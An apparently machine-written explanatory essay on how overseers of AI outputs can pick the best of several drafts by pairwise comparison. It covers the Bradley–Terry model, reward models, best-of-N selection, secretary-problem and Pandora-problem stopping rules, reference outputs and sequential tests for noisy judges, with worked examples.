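# Choosing Among AI Outputs One at a Time by Pairwise Comparison

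## The selection problem and why overseers compare instead of scoring

A language model can give a different answer each time someone asks it the same question. A user who is unsure about an answer can therefore ask again, keep the better of the two, and repeat. This requires only the ability to tell which of two texts is better, which people often have even for work they would not know how to score.

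Suppose a donor asks a charity how it spent a grant, and a reviewer on its staff has a model draft the reply. The first draft is clear but leaves out the main figure. The second reads a little stiffly but includes the figure, so the reviewer prefers it. The third is worse than the second. The fourth is slightly better than the second, so she keeps the fourth instead. She could not give any of these drafts a numerical score, and she does not know how far the fourth falls short of the best reply the model could write. She must decide whether to send the fourth or ask for a fifth based on three comparisons, each between two drafts.

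ChatGPT users have been in much the same position. *Extend*, a user's post on OpenAI's community forum, reports that after each regenerated answer the interface displayed the question "Was this response better or worse?" The user often could not answer because a server error had replaced the first response, leaving nothing to compare.

### The parts of the problem

The *overseer* is the person or system that judges the outputs and decides which one to use. It may be a human reviewer or a *model judge*, a language model instructed to compare or score outputs. Each output is a *candidate*. In a *comparison*, the overseer judges only which of two candidates is better, whereas a *score* is a number the overseer gives to a single candidate without reference to another. In practice, schemes often loosen the definition of a comparison slightly. For example, Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise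 Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, let their model judges answer "no preference", reasoning that two solutions may be equally right or equally wrong and that forcing a choice would only add noise.

When candidates arrive one after another, the natural procedure is to keep the best so far, the *champion*, and compare it with each new arrival, the *challenger*. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes this procedure in practice: shuffle the N outputs, compare the first two, compare the winner with the next output, and so on, then return the final champion. This takes N − 1 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take N(N − 1)/2. For eight candidates, the overseer makes 7 comparisons instead of 28.

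*Recall* is the ability to return to a candidate the overseer passed over. Text takes little space to store, so recall is usually available, but it depends on the software. Another ChatGPT user, in *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, complained that regenerating an answer had begun to delete the earlier one permanently. An overseer who may keep a champion and never makes a mistake loses nothing by forgetting the defeated candidates, since each was worse than one she kept. If some of her verdicts are wrong, recall is useful because she may have discarded the best candidate.

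Generating a candidate takes computation and time. Judging takes a person's attention, or more computation if the judge is a model. Guan and Du consider generating candidates easy and identifying the best one hard, which is plausible for short answers and more so for long reports that an expert has to read. The two steps can also compete for the same resources. *BOSS* (2026), a selection method for reasoning problems, has a single budget of tokens (the units of text that models read and write) for both. It uses whatever remains after generation for pairwise judgments, and if nothing remains, it returns the most common answer.

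How the overseer should choose also depends on her aim. She may want the very best candidate, in which case even a close second counts as a failure. She may want a candidate that is good on average, in which case a near miss is almost as good as the best. Or she may want to balance quality against the resources spent, in which case she should stop as soon as the improvement she expects from one more draft is worth less than the resources needed to produce and read it. This last aim is awkward for someone who can only compare, because it depends on how much better the next draft is likely to be, and a comparison shows only which draft is better, not by how much.

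One way around the difficulty is to measure success by comparisons too. A candidate's *quantile* is the share of fresh outputs from the same source that it would beat, so each comparison with a fresh output is direct evidence about the quantile. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) similarly judge selection methods by win rate, which is how often the selected output wins a comparison. They argue that the usual measure, expected true reward, may mean little in many practical settings.

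### The case for comparisons, and what they leave out

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a scheme based on scores before he turned to comparisons. In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital, he imagined an AI system that estimates how a human overseer would rate each possible action from 0 to 1 after long thought, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In a later post on the same site, *Optimizing with comparisons*, he imagined giving the ratings himself and found it very hard.

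Christiano's first difficulty with scoring is that a rating depends on the alternatives. The overseer may rate a weak model's draft 0.9, then rate the same draft 0.5 after seeing what a stronger model can produce. She could try to spread her ratings over the whole scale so that every important difference between drafts changes the number. The ratings would then have to be sensitive enough to reward small improvements, and consistent enough that a draft rated 0.71 on Monday is worse than one rated 0.72 on Friday. Christiano sees a tension here, since finer distinctions make it harder to keep the ratings consistent.

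Ratings that are right on average can still be noisy. Suppose two drafts have true merits of 0.70 and 0.72, and an overseer's ratings scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, she will rank the drafts in the wrong order about 39% of the time. An overseer who only has to decide which draft is better does not need to place either on a scale, and can look directly at the missing figure or the clumsy sentence.

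How much this saves is an empirical question. Overseers also make errors when comparing, and they gain nothing if they silently rate each draft and pick the one with the higher number. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that people judge two things better when they see them together. Guan and Du defend this claim with the example of an optometrist, who shows patients two lenses and asks which is better rather than asking for their prescription. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point about raters who could not say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the better of two. Evaluators have largely adopted comparison in practice. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, uses head-to-head comparison by human experts as its main measure because such work is hard to grade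 automatically. Comparison is not always better, though. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a well-informed grader that scored each proof separately selected better proofs than pairwise methods did.

Comparing two candidates doesn't tell the overseer whether either is good enough. If all four drafts to the donor misstate the grant, the reviewer's three verdicts may be exactly the same as before. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, call the winner in such a case the "least bad" option. They argue that on hard prompts, where acceptable outputs are rare, drawing more candidates raises the risk of approving an unacceptable one. In their experiment, a small model continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier stood in for human taste. As the number of candidates per prompt rose from 1 to 32, the average quality of the selected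 text improved, but the number of unacceptable texts that passed as acceptable rose from 104 to 210. The test was small and synthetic, but the underlying point does not depend on it. They propose giving the judge a third option, which is to reject every candidate. An overseer can get a similar effect by comparing candidates with a *reference output*, a fixed text of known standard that is not itself up for selection.

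Comparisons also lose the size of a difference, and *Approval directed agents* contains a good illustration of why that can matter. An AI system is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If she gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, the system will drive across, because crossing is the best action 99 times in 100. Christiano gives two remedies. The overseer can judge the decision by what the system knew at the time, and rate the crossing badly unless the system knew that the bridge was safe. Or she can give ratings that reflect how bad a collapse would be. A bare "better" or "worse" leaves her only the first remedy. Christiano's own proposal allows for graded comparisons, from −1 to 1, but he suspects that plain verdicts would be easiest for the reviewer and thinks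 them adequate for most of the uses he has in mind. (Where verdicts run in a circle, he treats the choice as a two-player game.)

### The Bradley–Terry model

A *noisy comparison* is one that sometimes names the worse candidate. To reason about noisy comparisons one needs some account of how often they go wrong, and the usual account is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to the 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry that gave it its name. Each candidate has a positive number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

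P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

If draft A has strength 3 and draft B has strength 1, A wins with probability 3/4, so an overseer who compared them independently a hundred times would pick B about 25 times. If a third draft, C, has strength 6, it beats A with probability 6/9, or about 67%, and beats B with probability 6/7, or about 86%. The model can predict the result of C against B from the other two pairs, without anyone comparing C and B. Close calls are unreliable under this model, since with strengths of 1.1 and 1 the better candidate wins only about 52% of the time.

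Strengths of 30, 10 and 60 would give the same probabilities as 3, 1 and 6, and so would 0.03, 0.01 and 0.06. Only the ratios matter, so no number of comparisons could distinguish these cases. Statisticians often work with the logarithm of strength, which they call utility. The winning probability then depends on the difference between two utilities, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. The analyst has to fix the zero by convention, for instance by making the utilities sum to zero. This is the reviewer's problem in formal terms, since a strength of 3 may belong to an excellent draft or to the better of two bad ones.

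Even relative strengths are meaningful only where comparisons connect the candidates. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset in which people compare poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code. Such data cannot show whether a given poem is better than a given program. The model also puts all candidates in a single order, so it cannot represent preferences that form a cycle.

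### From comparisons to reward models and best-of-N

Few overseers can judge every output a model produces, so researchers train a second network to predict their verdicts. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this for simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked which behaviour they preferred, usually within three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a network, the *reward model*, to predict these choices by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between two clips' total predicted rewards. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people still make errors when one clip is far better. They then used a standard learning algorithm to train the agent to maximise predicted reward, while people compared new clips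 of its behaviour. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents came close to matching agents trained on the true reward in all eight robotics tasks. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour.

The 2017 paper is often cited as the authority for preferring comparisons to scores, but its evidence is mixed. The researchers report, from their experience of running the study, that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, but they offer no measurement of this. They did measure whether a network learns better from comparisons or from the true total rewards, both supplied by a computer. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, while neither was consistently ahead on the Atari games.

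The same method applies to language models, with two answers to one prompt in place of two clips. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The network learns from many such pairs to score any single answer. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes training on pairs with a Bradley–Terry objective as still typical for reward models. Because the comparisons determine only the differences between scores, the zero point is arbitrary, and a reward of 2.4 does not by itself show that an answer is good enough.

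The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-N*, which Sriraman and Block call widely used. It draws N candidates for a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. An overseer without scores can select by comparison instead, running the champion procedure through all N candidates. Both methods require choosing N beforehand, and a larger N is not always better when the judge is imperfect. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), the winners' scores kept rising with N while their accuracy peaked and then fell.

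The charity's reviewer has no N, so she needs a *stopping rule*, a rule fixed in advance for when to stop drawing or comparing, based only on verdicts. The rule must determine how long she should continue if every verdict is correct and, if some are wrong, how many times she should repeat a comparison before trusting it, since each repetition takes time she could spend on a new draft. Her drafts may also come from different sources. Two models, or one model under two sets of instructions, will differ in their *quality distribution*, meaning how often they produce outputs of each level of quality. She then has to decide which source to draw from next and how much a win over a draft from the weaker source should count.

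## When to stop if every comparison is correct

Assume that the overseer never makes a mistake, so that whenever she compares two candidates she names the better one. Assume also that all candidates come from one source, that each is independent of the others, and that no two are exactly equally good. She still cannot tell how good her champion is, and she still has to decide when to stop. The right rule depends on whether she can go back to an earlier candidate, and on whether she knows anything about a candidate beyond which others it beats. (Worked figures that carry no source are original arithmetic.)

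### If a rejected candidate is gone for good

Without recall, the charity's reviewer must either send each draft when it appears or lose it. This is the secretary problem, which circulated among mathematicians in the 1950s and reached print in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column in 1960. *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (Ferguson, 1989) lists the assumptions of its simplest form. An employer sees a known number N of applicants in random order. He can rank those he has seen, must accept or reject each before seeing the next, cannot recall anyone, and succeeds only if he hires the best of the N.

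A draft that loses to an earlier one cannot be the best of the N, so the reviewer should consider only drafts that beat every draft before them. When draft number j does so, the chance that it is the best of the N is j/N. This chance rises with j, while the prospect of doing better by waiting shrinks. The best rule is therefore to pass over the first k drafts and then take the first one that beats every draft before it. If no such draft arrives, she has to take the last.

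It remains to find k. The best draft is equally likely to arrive in any position, so it is number j with probability 1/N. If j is k or less, she loses it. If j is larger, she is still looking when it arrives only if the best of the previous j − 1 drafts was among the k she passed over, which has probability k/(j − 1). Multiplying the two probabilities and adding over every j from k + 1 to N gives her chance of ending with the best draft:

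P(k) = (k/N) × [1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/(N − 1)].

With ten drafts, passing over the first three gives a chance of success of 0.3 × (1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/9), or about 0.399. Passing over four is almost as good, at 0.398, while passing over two gives 0.366. For large N, write x for the share of drafts she passes over. The formula then approaches −x ln x, which is largest when x is 1/e (about 0.368, where e is the base of natural logarithms). The chance of success is then also 1/e. So she should pass over roughly the first 37% and will get the best draft roughly 37% of the time, whether N is a hundred or a million.

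Even an overseer who never errs misses the best of ten drafts about 60% of the time. In 30% of cases, the best draft is among the first three, which she has already passed over, so she has to send the tenth however bad it is. In another 30%, she stops too early, at a draft that beats all the earlier ones but would have lost to a later one.

The rule also assumes she is indifferent between the second-best draft and the worst. If she would be happy with either of the best two, she can do much better. *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi, 2019) gives a limiting chance of about 0.574 of getting one of them. If she wants the lowest expected rank, where the best draft has rank 1, the optimal rule's expected rank approaches about 3.87 as N grows. The secretary rule's expected rank is about 20 with a hundred drafts, because whenever the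 best draft is among those she passed over, she ends up with whatever comes last.

To minimize the expected rank of her choice, the reviewer should accept weaker drafts as fewer remain. With ten drafts, she should pass over the first three, then accept the fourth or fifth only if it is the best so far. She should accept the sixth or seventh if it is among the best two so far, the eighth if it is among the best three, and the ninth if it is among the best five. Her expected rank is then 2.56. This rule takes more comparisons than the secretary rule because she has to know how a draft ranks among all those before it, not only whether it beats the champion.

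The same ten drafts show what recall is worth. The table gives the expected quantile of the draft she ends up with.

| Rule for ten drafts | Expected quantile |
|---|---|
| Send the first draft | 0.500 |
| No recall, secretary rule | 0.725 |
| No recall, rule for lowest expected rank | 0.767 |
| No recall, but each draft's quantile is visible | 0.861 |
| Recall, comparisons only | 0.909 |

In the fourth row, the overseer stops if the current draft's quantile exceeds the quantile she could expect by continuing, a rule that Ferguson traces to Leo Moser in 1956. That expectation is 0 with no drafts left, and if it is E with some number of drafts left, it is (1 + E²)/2 with one more. Even though she knows the quantiles, she does worse than an overseer who can only compare drafts but may keep her champion.

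All these rules require knowing N, but a reviewer working to a deadline may not know how many drafts she will have time to see. Goldenshluger and colleagues compute results for the case where every number up to some maximum is equally likely and the process can end before she has chosen anything. Her chance of getting the best draft falls to 0.351 when the maximum is 10 and approaches 2/e², about 0.271, as the maximum grows. The expected rank, which settles near 3.87 when N is known, now grows without limit. It is 4.7 when the maximum is 100 and 109 when the maximum is a million.

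With other beliefs about N, it can even be best for her to stop accepting drafts for a while. In one of their examples, there are almost certainly either at most 20 drafts or more than 80, and the aim is to get one of the best three. The optimal rule passes over the first four drafts, accepts a best-so-far draft from the fifth to the fifteenth, and rejects everything from the sixteenth to the thirtieth. By then a short sequence would be nearly or completely over, so if drafts are still coming, there are probably many more to come and waiting is better. The simple rule can also fail when each interview has a cost. Lorenzen (1981), in *Optimal Stopping with Sampling Cost*, showed that the best rule then no longer has a single cutoff, and according to *Incentivizing Hidden Types in Secretary Problem* (2022) it stops sooner.

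An overseer of AI outputs rarely faces this problem with text. She normally needs both the new draft and the champion in front of her to compare them, and if she can still read the champion, she can usually still send it. The ChatGPT users who lost earlier answers lost them because of a server error or a choice in the interface, which better software could fix. The no-recall case fits better when an output is useful only at a particular moment. For example, an AI system might suggest a bid in an auction or a move in a negotiation, and the suggestion may be worthless five minutes later even though its text is still on file.

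Some cases fall between full recall and none, because going back might work. *Competition and Recall in Selection Problems* (2021) describes a variant in which the employer may return to an earlier applicant, who refuses with a probability that depends on when the offer comes. Ferguson gives the example of the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who considered eleven women as possible second wives after his first wife died in 1611. He was strongly drawn to the fifth, but his friends persuaded him to propose to the fourth, who turned him down because he had waited too long. He eventually married the fifth. Stored drafts remain available, so we assume full recall in the rest of the argument.

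### If she can keep the champion but each draft has a cost

Suppose each draft takes time or money to produce, read and compare. Otherwise, a reviewer who can keep the best draft so far would have no reason to stop. After each comparison, she keeps the winner as her champion and decides whether to request another challenger.

The record of wins and losses doesn't help her decide when to stop. Suppose her first draft has beaten eight challengers in a row, so it looks exceptional and further drafts seem a waste of money. A colleague has also seen nine drafts, but each one beat the last, so the ninth is her champion and the drafts seem to be improving. The two champions still have exactly the same expected quantile, and the next challenger is equally likely to beat either.

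Wins and losses don't show how good a batch of drafts is, because the order in which drafts arrive is unrelated to their quality. Suppose someone shuffles nine drafts and hands them over one at a time. The shuffle determines when the best draft arrives, and therefore the whole pattern of wins and losses, but it doesn't change the best draft. A long winning streak shows that the best of the nine came early, but not whether the nine were a good batch. Comparing every pair wouldn't show this either, since a complete ranking only shows how the drafts compare with each other.

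Her champion after n drafts is therefore just the best of n random drafts, whatever the history. The next draft is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1, so it beats the champion with probability 1/(n + 1). Hence the champion's expected quantile is

n/(n + 1).

One more draft raises this to (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the expected gain from drawing it is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) − n/(n + 1) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

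The gain from drawing another draft is 1/6 after one draft, 1/30 after four, and 1/110 after nine. If the reviewer values a draft at its quantile, she should draw again as long as this gain exceeds the cost of a draft. Because the gain depends only on the number of drafts so far, the best rule is to draw a fixed number, which she can work out before she sees any drafts.

No rule that uses only comparisons can do better than stopping after the best fixed number of drafts. A rule such as "stop when the champion has won four times in a row" stops after different numbers of drafts on different occasions, but whenever it stops after n drafts, the champion's expected quantile is still n/(n + 1) and the total cost is still n times the cost of one draft. The rule's expected result is therefore an average of the results for fixed numbers, which cannot exceed the best of them. The argument still works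 if she values quality in some other way, because the expected value of the best of n drafts always rises by smaller and smaller steps. But the best n changes, because it depends on how much better the top drafts are than the middling ones. She can't learn that from comparisons, so she needs some other basis for choosing n.

Suppose a draft's value is its quantile, and 0.01 is subtracted for each draft requested. The ninth draft raises the expected quantile of the best draft by 1/90, or 0.0111, which is more than 0.01. The tenth would raise it by only 1/110, or 0.0091, so the person choosing should stop at nine. The expected quantile is then 0.90, and subtracting 0.09 for the nine drafts leaves a net value of 0.81. She doesn't have to be exact, since stopping anywhere from 7 to 12 drafts loses less than 0.01 of net value.

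Even if the champion is good on average, it can be bad in a particular case. The chance that the best of n drafts exceeds a given quantile x is 1 − xⁿ, so after nine drafts her champion has only a 61% chance of being in the top tenth of what the model produces. For 95% confidence, she needs 29 drafts to get one in the top tenth and 59 to get one in the top twentieth. These numbers don't depend on the model or the prompt, provided that the drafts are independent. If she rewrites her instructions after seeing the third draft, the fourth comes from a different distribution and the argument no longer applies.

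### If comparisons are the scarce resource

In some settings, drafts are easy to produce but slow to judge. The overseer may have a thousand candidates but time for only eight comparisons. She might hope to do better by using each verdict to choose the next pair.

Wu (2026), in *Quantum ordinal optimization under a fixed comparison budget*, proved that she cannot. Most of the paper concerns quantum computers, but to measure their advantage Wu first had to establish the best that ordinary comparisons can do. Suppose there are n candidates and the overseer can make q error-free comparisons, with q smaller than n. She wants to end up with one of the best r. No procedure gives her a better chance than picking q + 1 candidates at random, without looking at them, and keeping the winner of q comparisons. Her chance of success is

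1 − C(n − r, q + 1) / C(n, q + 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that all q + 1 candidates miss the top r. With a thousand candidates, one comparison gives a 9.8% chance of getting one of the best fifty and two comparisons give 14.3%. Eight comparisons give about 37%.

To prove this, we can draw a dot for each candidate and a line between any two that the overseer has compared. The candidate she finally chooses and all the dots connected to it, directly or through others, form a group. Connecting m dots takes at least m − 1 lines, so with q comparisons this group has at most q + 1 members. The comparisons within the group show how its members rank against each other but, by the same reasoning as for the shuffled pile, not where the group as a whole stands among the n candidates. Comparisons outside the group don't show this either.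 So the chosen candidate is at best the top member of a random group of q + 1.

The theorem rules out spreading comparisons over more candidates. She can cover eight drafts with four comparisons by pairing up the drafts, but she then has no basis for choosing among the four winners, and whichever she picks is only the best of two. If she instead compares a champion with four challengers in turn, she gets the best of five. As long as every comparison is correct, a knockout bracket does as well as this chain. With nine candidates, either method takes eight comparisons and finds the best of the nine.

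Wu counts only comparisons, not the work of producing candidates, whereas the earlier argument for nine drafts counted the work of producing each draft. The two results still agree in substance. When exact comparisons are the overseer's only information, she can do no better than best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Beyond carrying the current winner forward, she gains nothing from using verdicts to decide when to stop or what to compare. Wu's theorem assumes every comparison is exact, and Wu notes that an overseer who sees performance only through noisy trials cannot make exact comparisons directly.

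### If she can see how good each draft is

If the reviewer has a reliable score for every draft, a fixed number of drafts is no longer best, because she can stop early after a high-scoring draft and continue after a run of poor ones.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a general form of this problem, which he called Pandora's problem. Pandora faces several closed boxes. Each contains a reward of unknown size, and she knows the probability distribution of each reward and the fee for opening each box. She can open boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes, and she keeps only the largest reward she has found. Weitzman gave each box a *reservation price*, which is the value z at which the expected improvement from opening the box just equals the fee c. If there is no delay in opening a box, z satisfies

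c = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where x is the reward in the box and E stands for the expected value. If Pandora already holds a reward of exactly z, she is indifferent between opening the box and stopping. Her best strategy is to open the box with the highest reservation price first and to stop once her best reward exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

This rule can give a surprising order when the boxes differ. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. With an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the company should develop omega first, because starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, compared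 with 55.9 for starting with alpha. Adjusted for delay, omega's reservation price is about 58.0 and alpha's is about 55.8. A reservation price depends only on the chance of rewards above it, so omega's 80% chance of failure matters less than its small chance of ending the search with a high reward.

Repeated drafts from one model are like an endless row of identical boxes. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) makes this connection, using a reward model to score the drafts. All the boxes have the same reservation price, so the rule is to draw until a draft reaches that single threshold, then stop. Weitzman points out that the threshold equals the expected net value of the whole search, and that recall is irrelevant because the draft that ends the search is always the latest one. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi also develop rules that learn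 the threshold from the scores as they arrive.

Return to the example with a cost of 0.01 and value equal to quantile. A fresh draft's quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It exceeds a threshold z with probability 1 − z, and when it does, it exceeds it by (1 − z)/2 on average. The expected improvement is therefore (1 − z)²/2. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives

z = 1 − √0.02 ≈ 0.859.

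So the reviewer should send the first draft that is better than about 86% of what the model produces. She draws about 7.1 drafts on average, and the one she sends has an expected quantile of 0.929. She gets better drafts and reads fewer of them than when she could only compare, and her net value, after a deduction for the drafts she draws, rises from 0.81 to 0.859. She stops at the first draft about one time in seven and needs more than nine about one time in four.

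In this example, seeing scores adds 0.049 to the net value. Scores add more when a few drafts are far better than the rest. Suppose the value of a draft follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and each draft subtracts 0.1 from the net value. The best fixed number of drafts is then nine or ten, with a net value of about 1.93. For the threshold rule, Kalayci and colleagues give the formula μ ln(μ/c), where μ is the mean and c is the amount subtracted per draft. The threshold and the net value are therefore both ln 10, or about 2.30. Seeing scores raises the net value by 19% here, compared with 6% in the first example.

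The gain also depends on drawing drafts one at a time. Weitzman notes that his model leaves out parallel search, deadlines, incomplete recall, risk aversion and learning about related distributions. Parallel search matters here because a computer can often produce eight drafts almost as quickly as one. An overseer in a hurry may prefer to order a batch and give up the chance to stop early.

### One reference output instead of scores

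To apply the threshold rule, the reviewer only needs to know whether a draft's quantile is above 0.859, not its exact value. She can learn this with one comparison per draft if she has a reference output whose own quantile is 0.859. She compares each new draft with the reference and sends the first one that beats it. This is the same draft she would have sent if she could see every quantile, so her net value is again 0.859.

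A reference with a known quantile can improve on a fixed number of drafts because the quantile adds information from outside the drafts. The earlier claim that comparisons cannot do this covered only comparisons among the drafts themselves. If the reviewer uses one of her own early drafts as the reference without knowing its quantile, that claim still applies, and her net value cannot exceed 0.81.

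Nor does the reference have to be in exactly the right place. With a reference at quantile t, the reviewer draws 1/(1 − t) drafts on average and ends with an expected quantile of (1 + t)/2. At a cost of 0.01 per draft this gives:

| Quantile of the reference | Average number of drafts | Expected quantile of the draft sent | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.730 |
| 0.70 | 3.3 | 0.850 | 0.817 |
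| 0.80 | 5 | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| 0.859 | 7.1 | 0.929 | 0.859 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.950 | 0.850 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.775 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −0.005 |

Any reference between about 0.68 and 0.94 does better than reading a fixed nine drafts. Setting the reference too high is more dangerous than setting it too low, because it keeps her reading drafts long after it is worthwhile, whereas a low reference quickly gets her a mediocre draft. She can guard against this by stopping after at most twenty drafts and, if none has beaten the reference, sending the best of them. With this limit, a reference at 0.859 still gives her a net value of 0.857, but she needs some extra comparisons to keep track of the best losing draft.

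Finding a text whose quantile she knows is harder. If she draws six drafts and uses the best as the reference, its expected quantile is 6/7, or 0.857, but it may happen to be exceptionally good. The chance that none of the next m drafts beats it is 6/(6 + m), which is still 10% after 54 more drafts. This chance falls so slowly that, without a limit on the number of drafts, the average wait for a better one is infinite.

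She can set a reference more reliably by drawing twenty drafts, ranking the top few and using the third best. This reference's expected quantile is also 0.857, but it is much less likely to be extreme. With it she needs ten drafts on average and gets an average net value of about 0.829, which is 0.019 more than from nine drafts and no reference. Drawing the twenty calibration drafts reduces her total net value by 0.20, so she has to use the same reference for about eleven selections to make up the loss, and for more if the comparisons used to rank those drafts also reduce net value.

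Those eleven selections would all have to be for the same prompt, because a quantile is defined relative to what one source produces for one prompt. The reviewer is unlikely to need eleven replies to the same donor's question, but she may well write many replies to similar questions. An approved letter from last year could then serve as a reference, if she can judge a reply about a school against one about a clinic. However, the letter's quantile would vary from one question to the next. Most drafts might beat it on an easy question, so she would stop too soon, and the model might never produce anything as good on a hard one. A reference is probably worth having for a recurring task with prompts of similar difficulty, but for a one-off request she would do better to decide on a number of drafts and keep the winner.

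## How many comparisons a reliable choice takes when judgments are noisy

An overseer whose verdicts are sometimes wrong has to decide how many times to repeat each comparison. We assume for now that repeated verdicts are independent, as they roughly would be if the charity's reviewer showed the same two drafts to a different colleague each time.

### Settling one pair

Suppose each colleague names the better draft with probability 0.6, and the reviewer accepts a 5% risk of choosing the worse one. If she fixes the number of colleagues in advance and follows the majority, she needs 67 of them, since 65 leaves a risk of 5.1%.

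In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a rule that needs fewer votes on average, because it stops as soon as one draft is far enough ahead. The odds that draft A is better start out even. Each vote for A multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each vote for B divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. When A leads by d votes, the odds are 1.5^d to 1. A 5% risk corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Since 1.5⁷ is 17.1 and 1.5⁸ is 25.6, the reviewer should keep asking until one draft leads by eight. The chance that the leading draft is the worse one is then 1/26.6, or 3.8%.

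The better draft finishes eight ahead 96.2% of the time and eight behind 3.8% of the time, so its average final lead is 7.40. Each comparison adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to its lead on average, so the reviewer needs an average of 7.40/0.2 = 37 comparisons. That is a little over half as many colleagues as she would need with a fixed number, and her risk is lower too. A fixed number would have to be about 77 to match that risk. Half the time she is done within 30 comparisons, but about one time in nine she needs more than 67. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer comparisons on average.

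| Chance that a verdict is right | Lead needed for 5% risk | Average comparisons | Fixed number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 15 | 136 | 269 |
| 0.60 | 8 | 37 | 67 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 5.6 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 2.4 | 3 |

The number of comparisons needed rises steeply as the judge becomes less accurate. Braverman, Mao and Weinberg (2016), in *Parallel Algorithms for Select and Partition with Noisy Comparisons*, write the chance of a correct verdict as 1/2 + γ/2 and note that the information in one comparison is proportional to γ². A judge who is right 60% of the time has a γ of 0.2, and one who is right 75% of the time has a γ of 0.5. The less accurate judge should therefore need (0.5/0.2)² = 6.25 times as many comparisons, which is close to the ratio in the table.

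The reviewer doesn't know how reliable her colleagues are on this pair. If the two drafts are closer than she assumed and each verdict is right only 55% of the time, requiring a lead of eight has a 17% chance of picking the worse draft and takes 53 comparisons on average. If the drafts are equally good, the test takes 64 comparisons on average and then picks one at random, which wastes time but does no other harm. She should choose the lead based on the smallest difference she cares about and accept that she will often get closer calls wrong.

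Some evidence suggests that stopping early avoids much of the work in practice, although it comes from scores, not comparisons. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied tests of language models that repeat every question a fixed number of times. His rule, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, stops once an estimate is precise enough. In nine trials of about 2,000 planned runs each, it would have removed between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule stops later when a model almost never succeeds, because one rare success may be what the evaluator most needs to see.

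### Why a chain and a bracket now differ

With exact comparisons, a knockout bracket does as well as a chain in which a champion meets each challenger in turn, but with noisy comparisons the two methods no longer do equally well. Suppose a judge compares eight drafts, is right 75% of the time on any pair, and compares no pair more than once.

In a bracket, the best draft has to win three rounds. It survives with probability 0.75³ = 0.42.

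In a chain, the number of wins it needs depends on when it arrives. If it comes last, it has to win only one comparison. If it comes seventh, it has to beat the champion and then the eighth draft, which makes two. If it comes second, it needs seven wins, and so does a draft that comes first, because it has to hold off all seven challengers. Each position is equally likely, so the best draft survives with probability

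(1/8) × (0.75 + 0.75² + … + 0.75⁶ + 2 × 0.75⁷) = 0.34.

In the chain, the best draft wins 75% of the time if it comes last and 13% of the time if it comes first. Later drafts have an advantage even when all eight are equally good and every verdict is a coin toss. The last draft then wins half the time and the first wins once in 128 times, while a bracket gives each draft the same chance.

Drawing more drafts hardly helps the chain. Even a superb champion loses to one challenger in four, so it rarely lasts. To find where this leads, let F be the chance that the champion's quantile is below some value x once the process has settled down. After each comparison the new champion is the better of the two drafts with probability 3/4 and the worse with probability 1/4, so

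F = ¾xF + ¼(F + x − xF), which gives F = x/(3 − 2x).

The expected quantile is one minus the area under this curve, or 0.676. A chain of eight drafts reaches 0.672, and even a chain of a million never passes 0.676. With exact comparisons, eight drafts give 0.889. A real judge will do better than these figures, because a superb draft should beat a mediocre one more than 75% of the time. But if the judge can still be wrong about a clear case, then past a certain point the reviewer should spend her time repeating comparisons rather than requesting more drafts.

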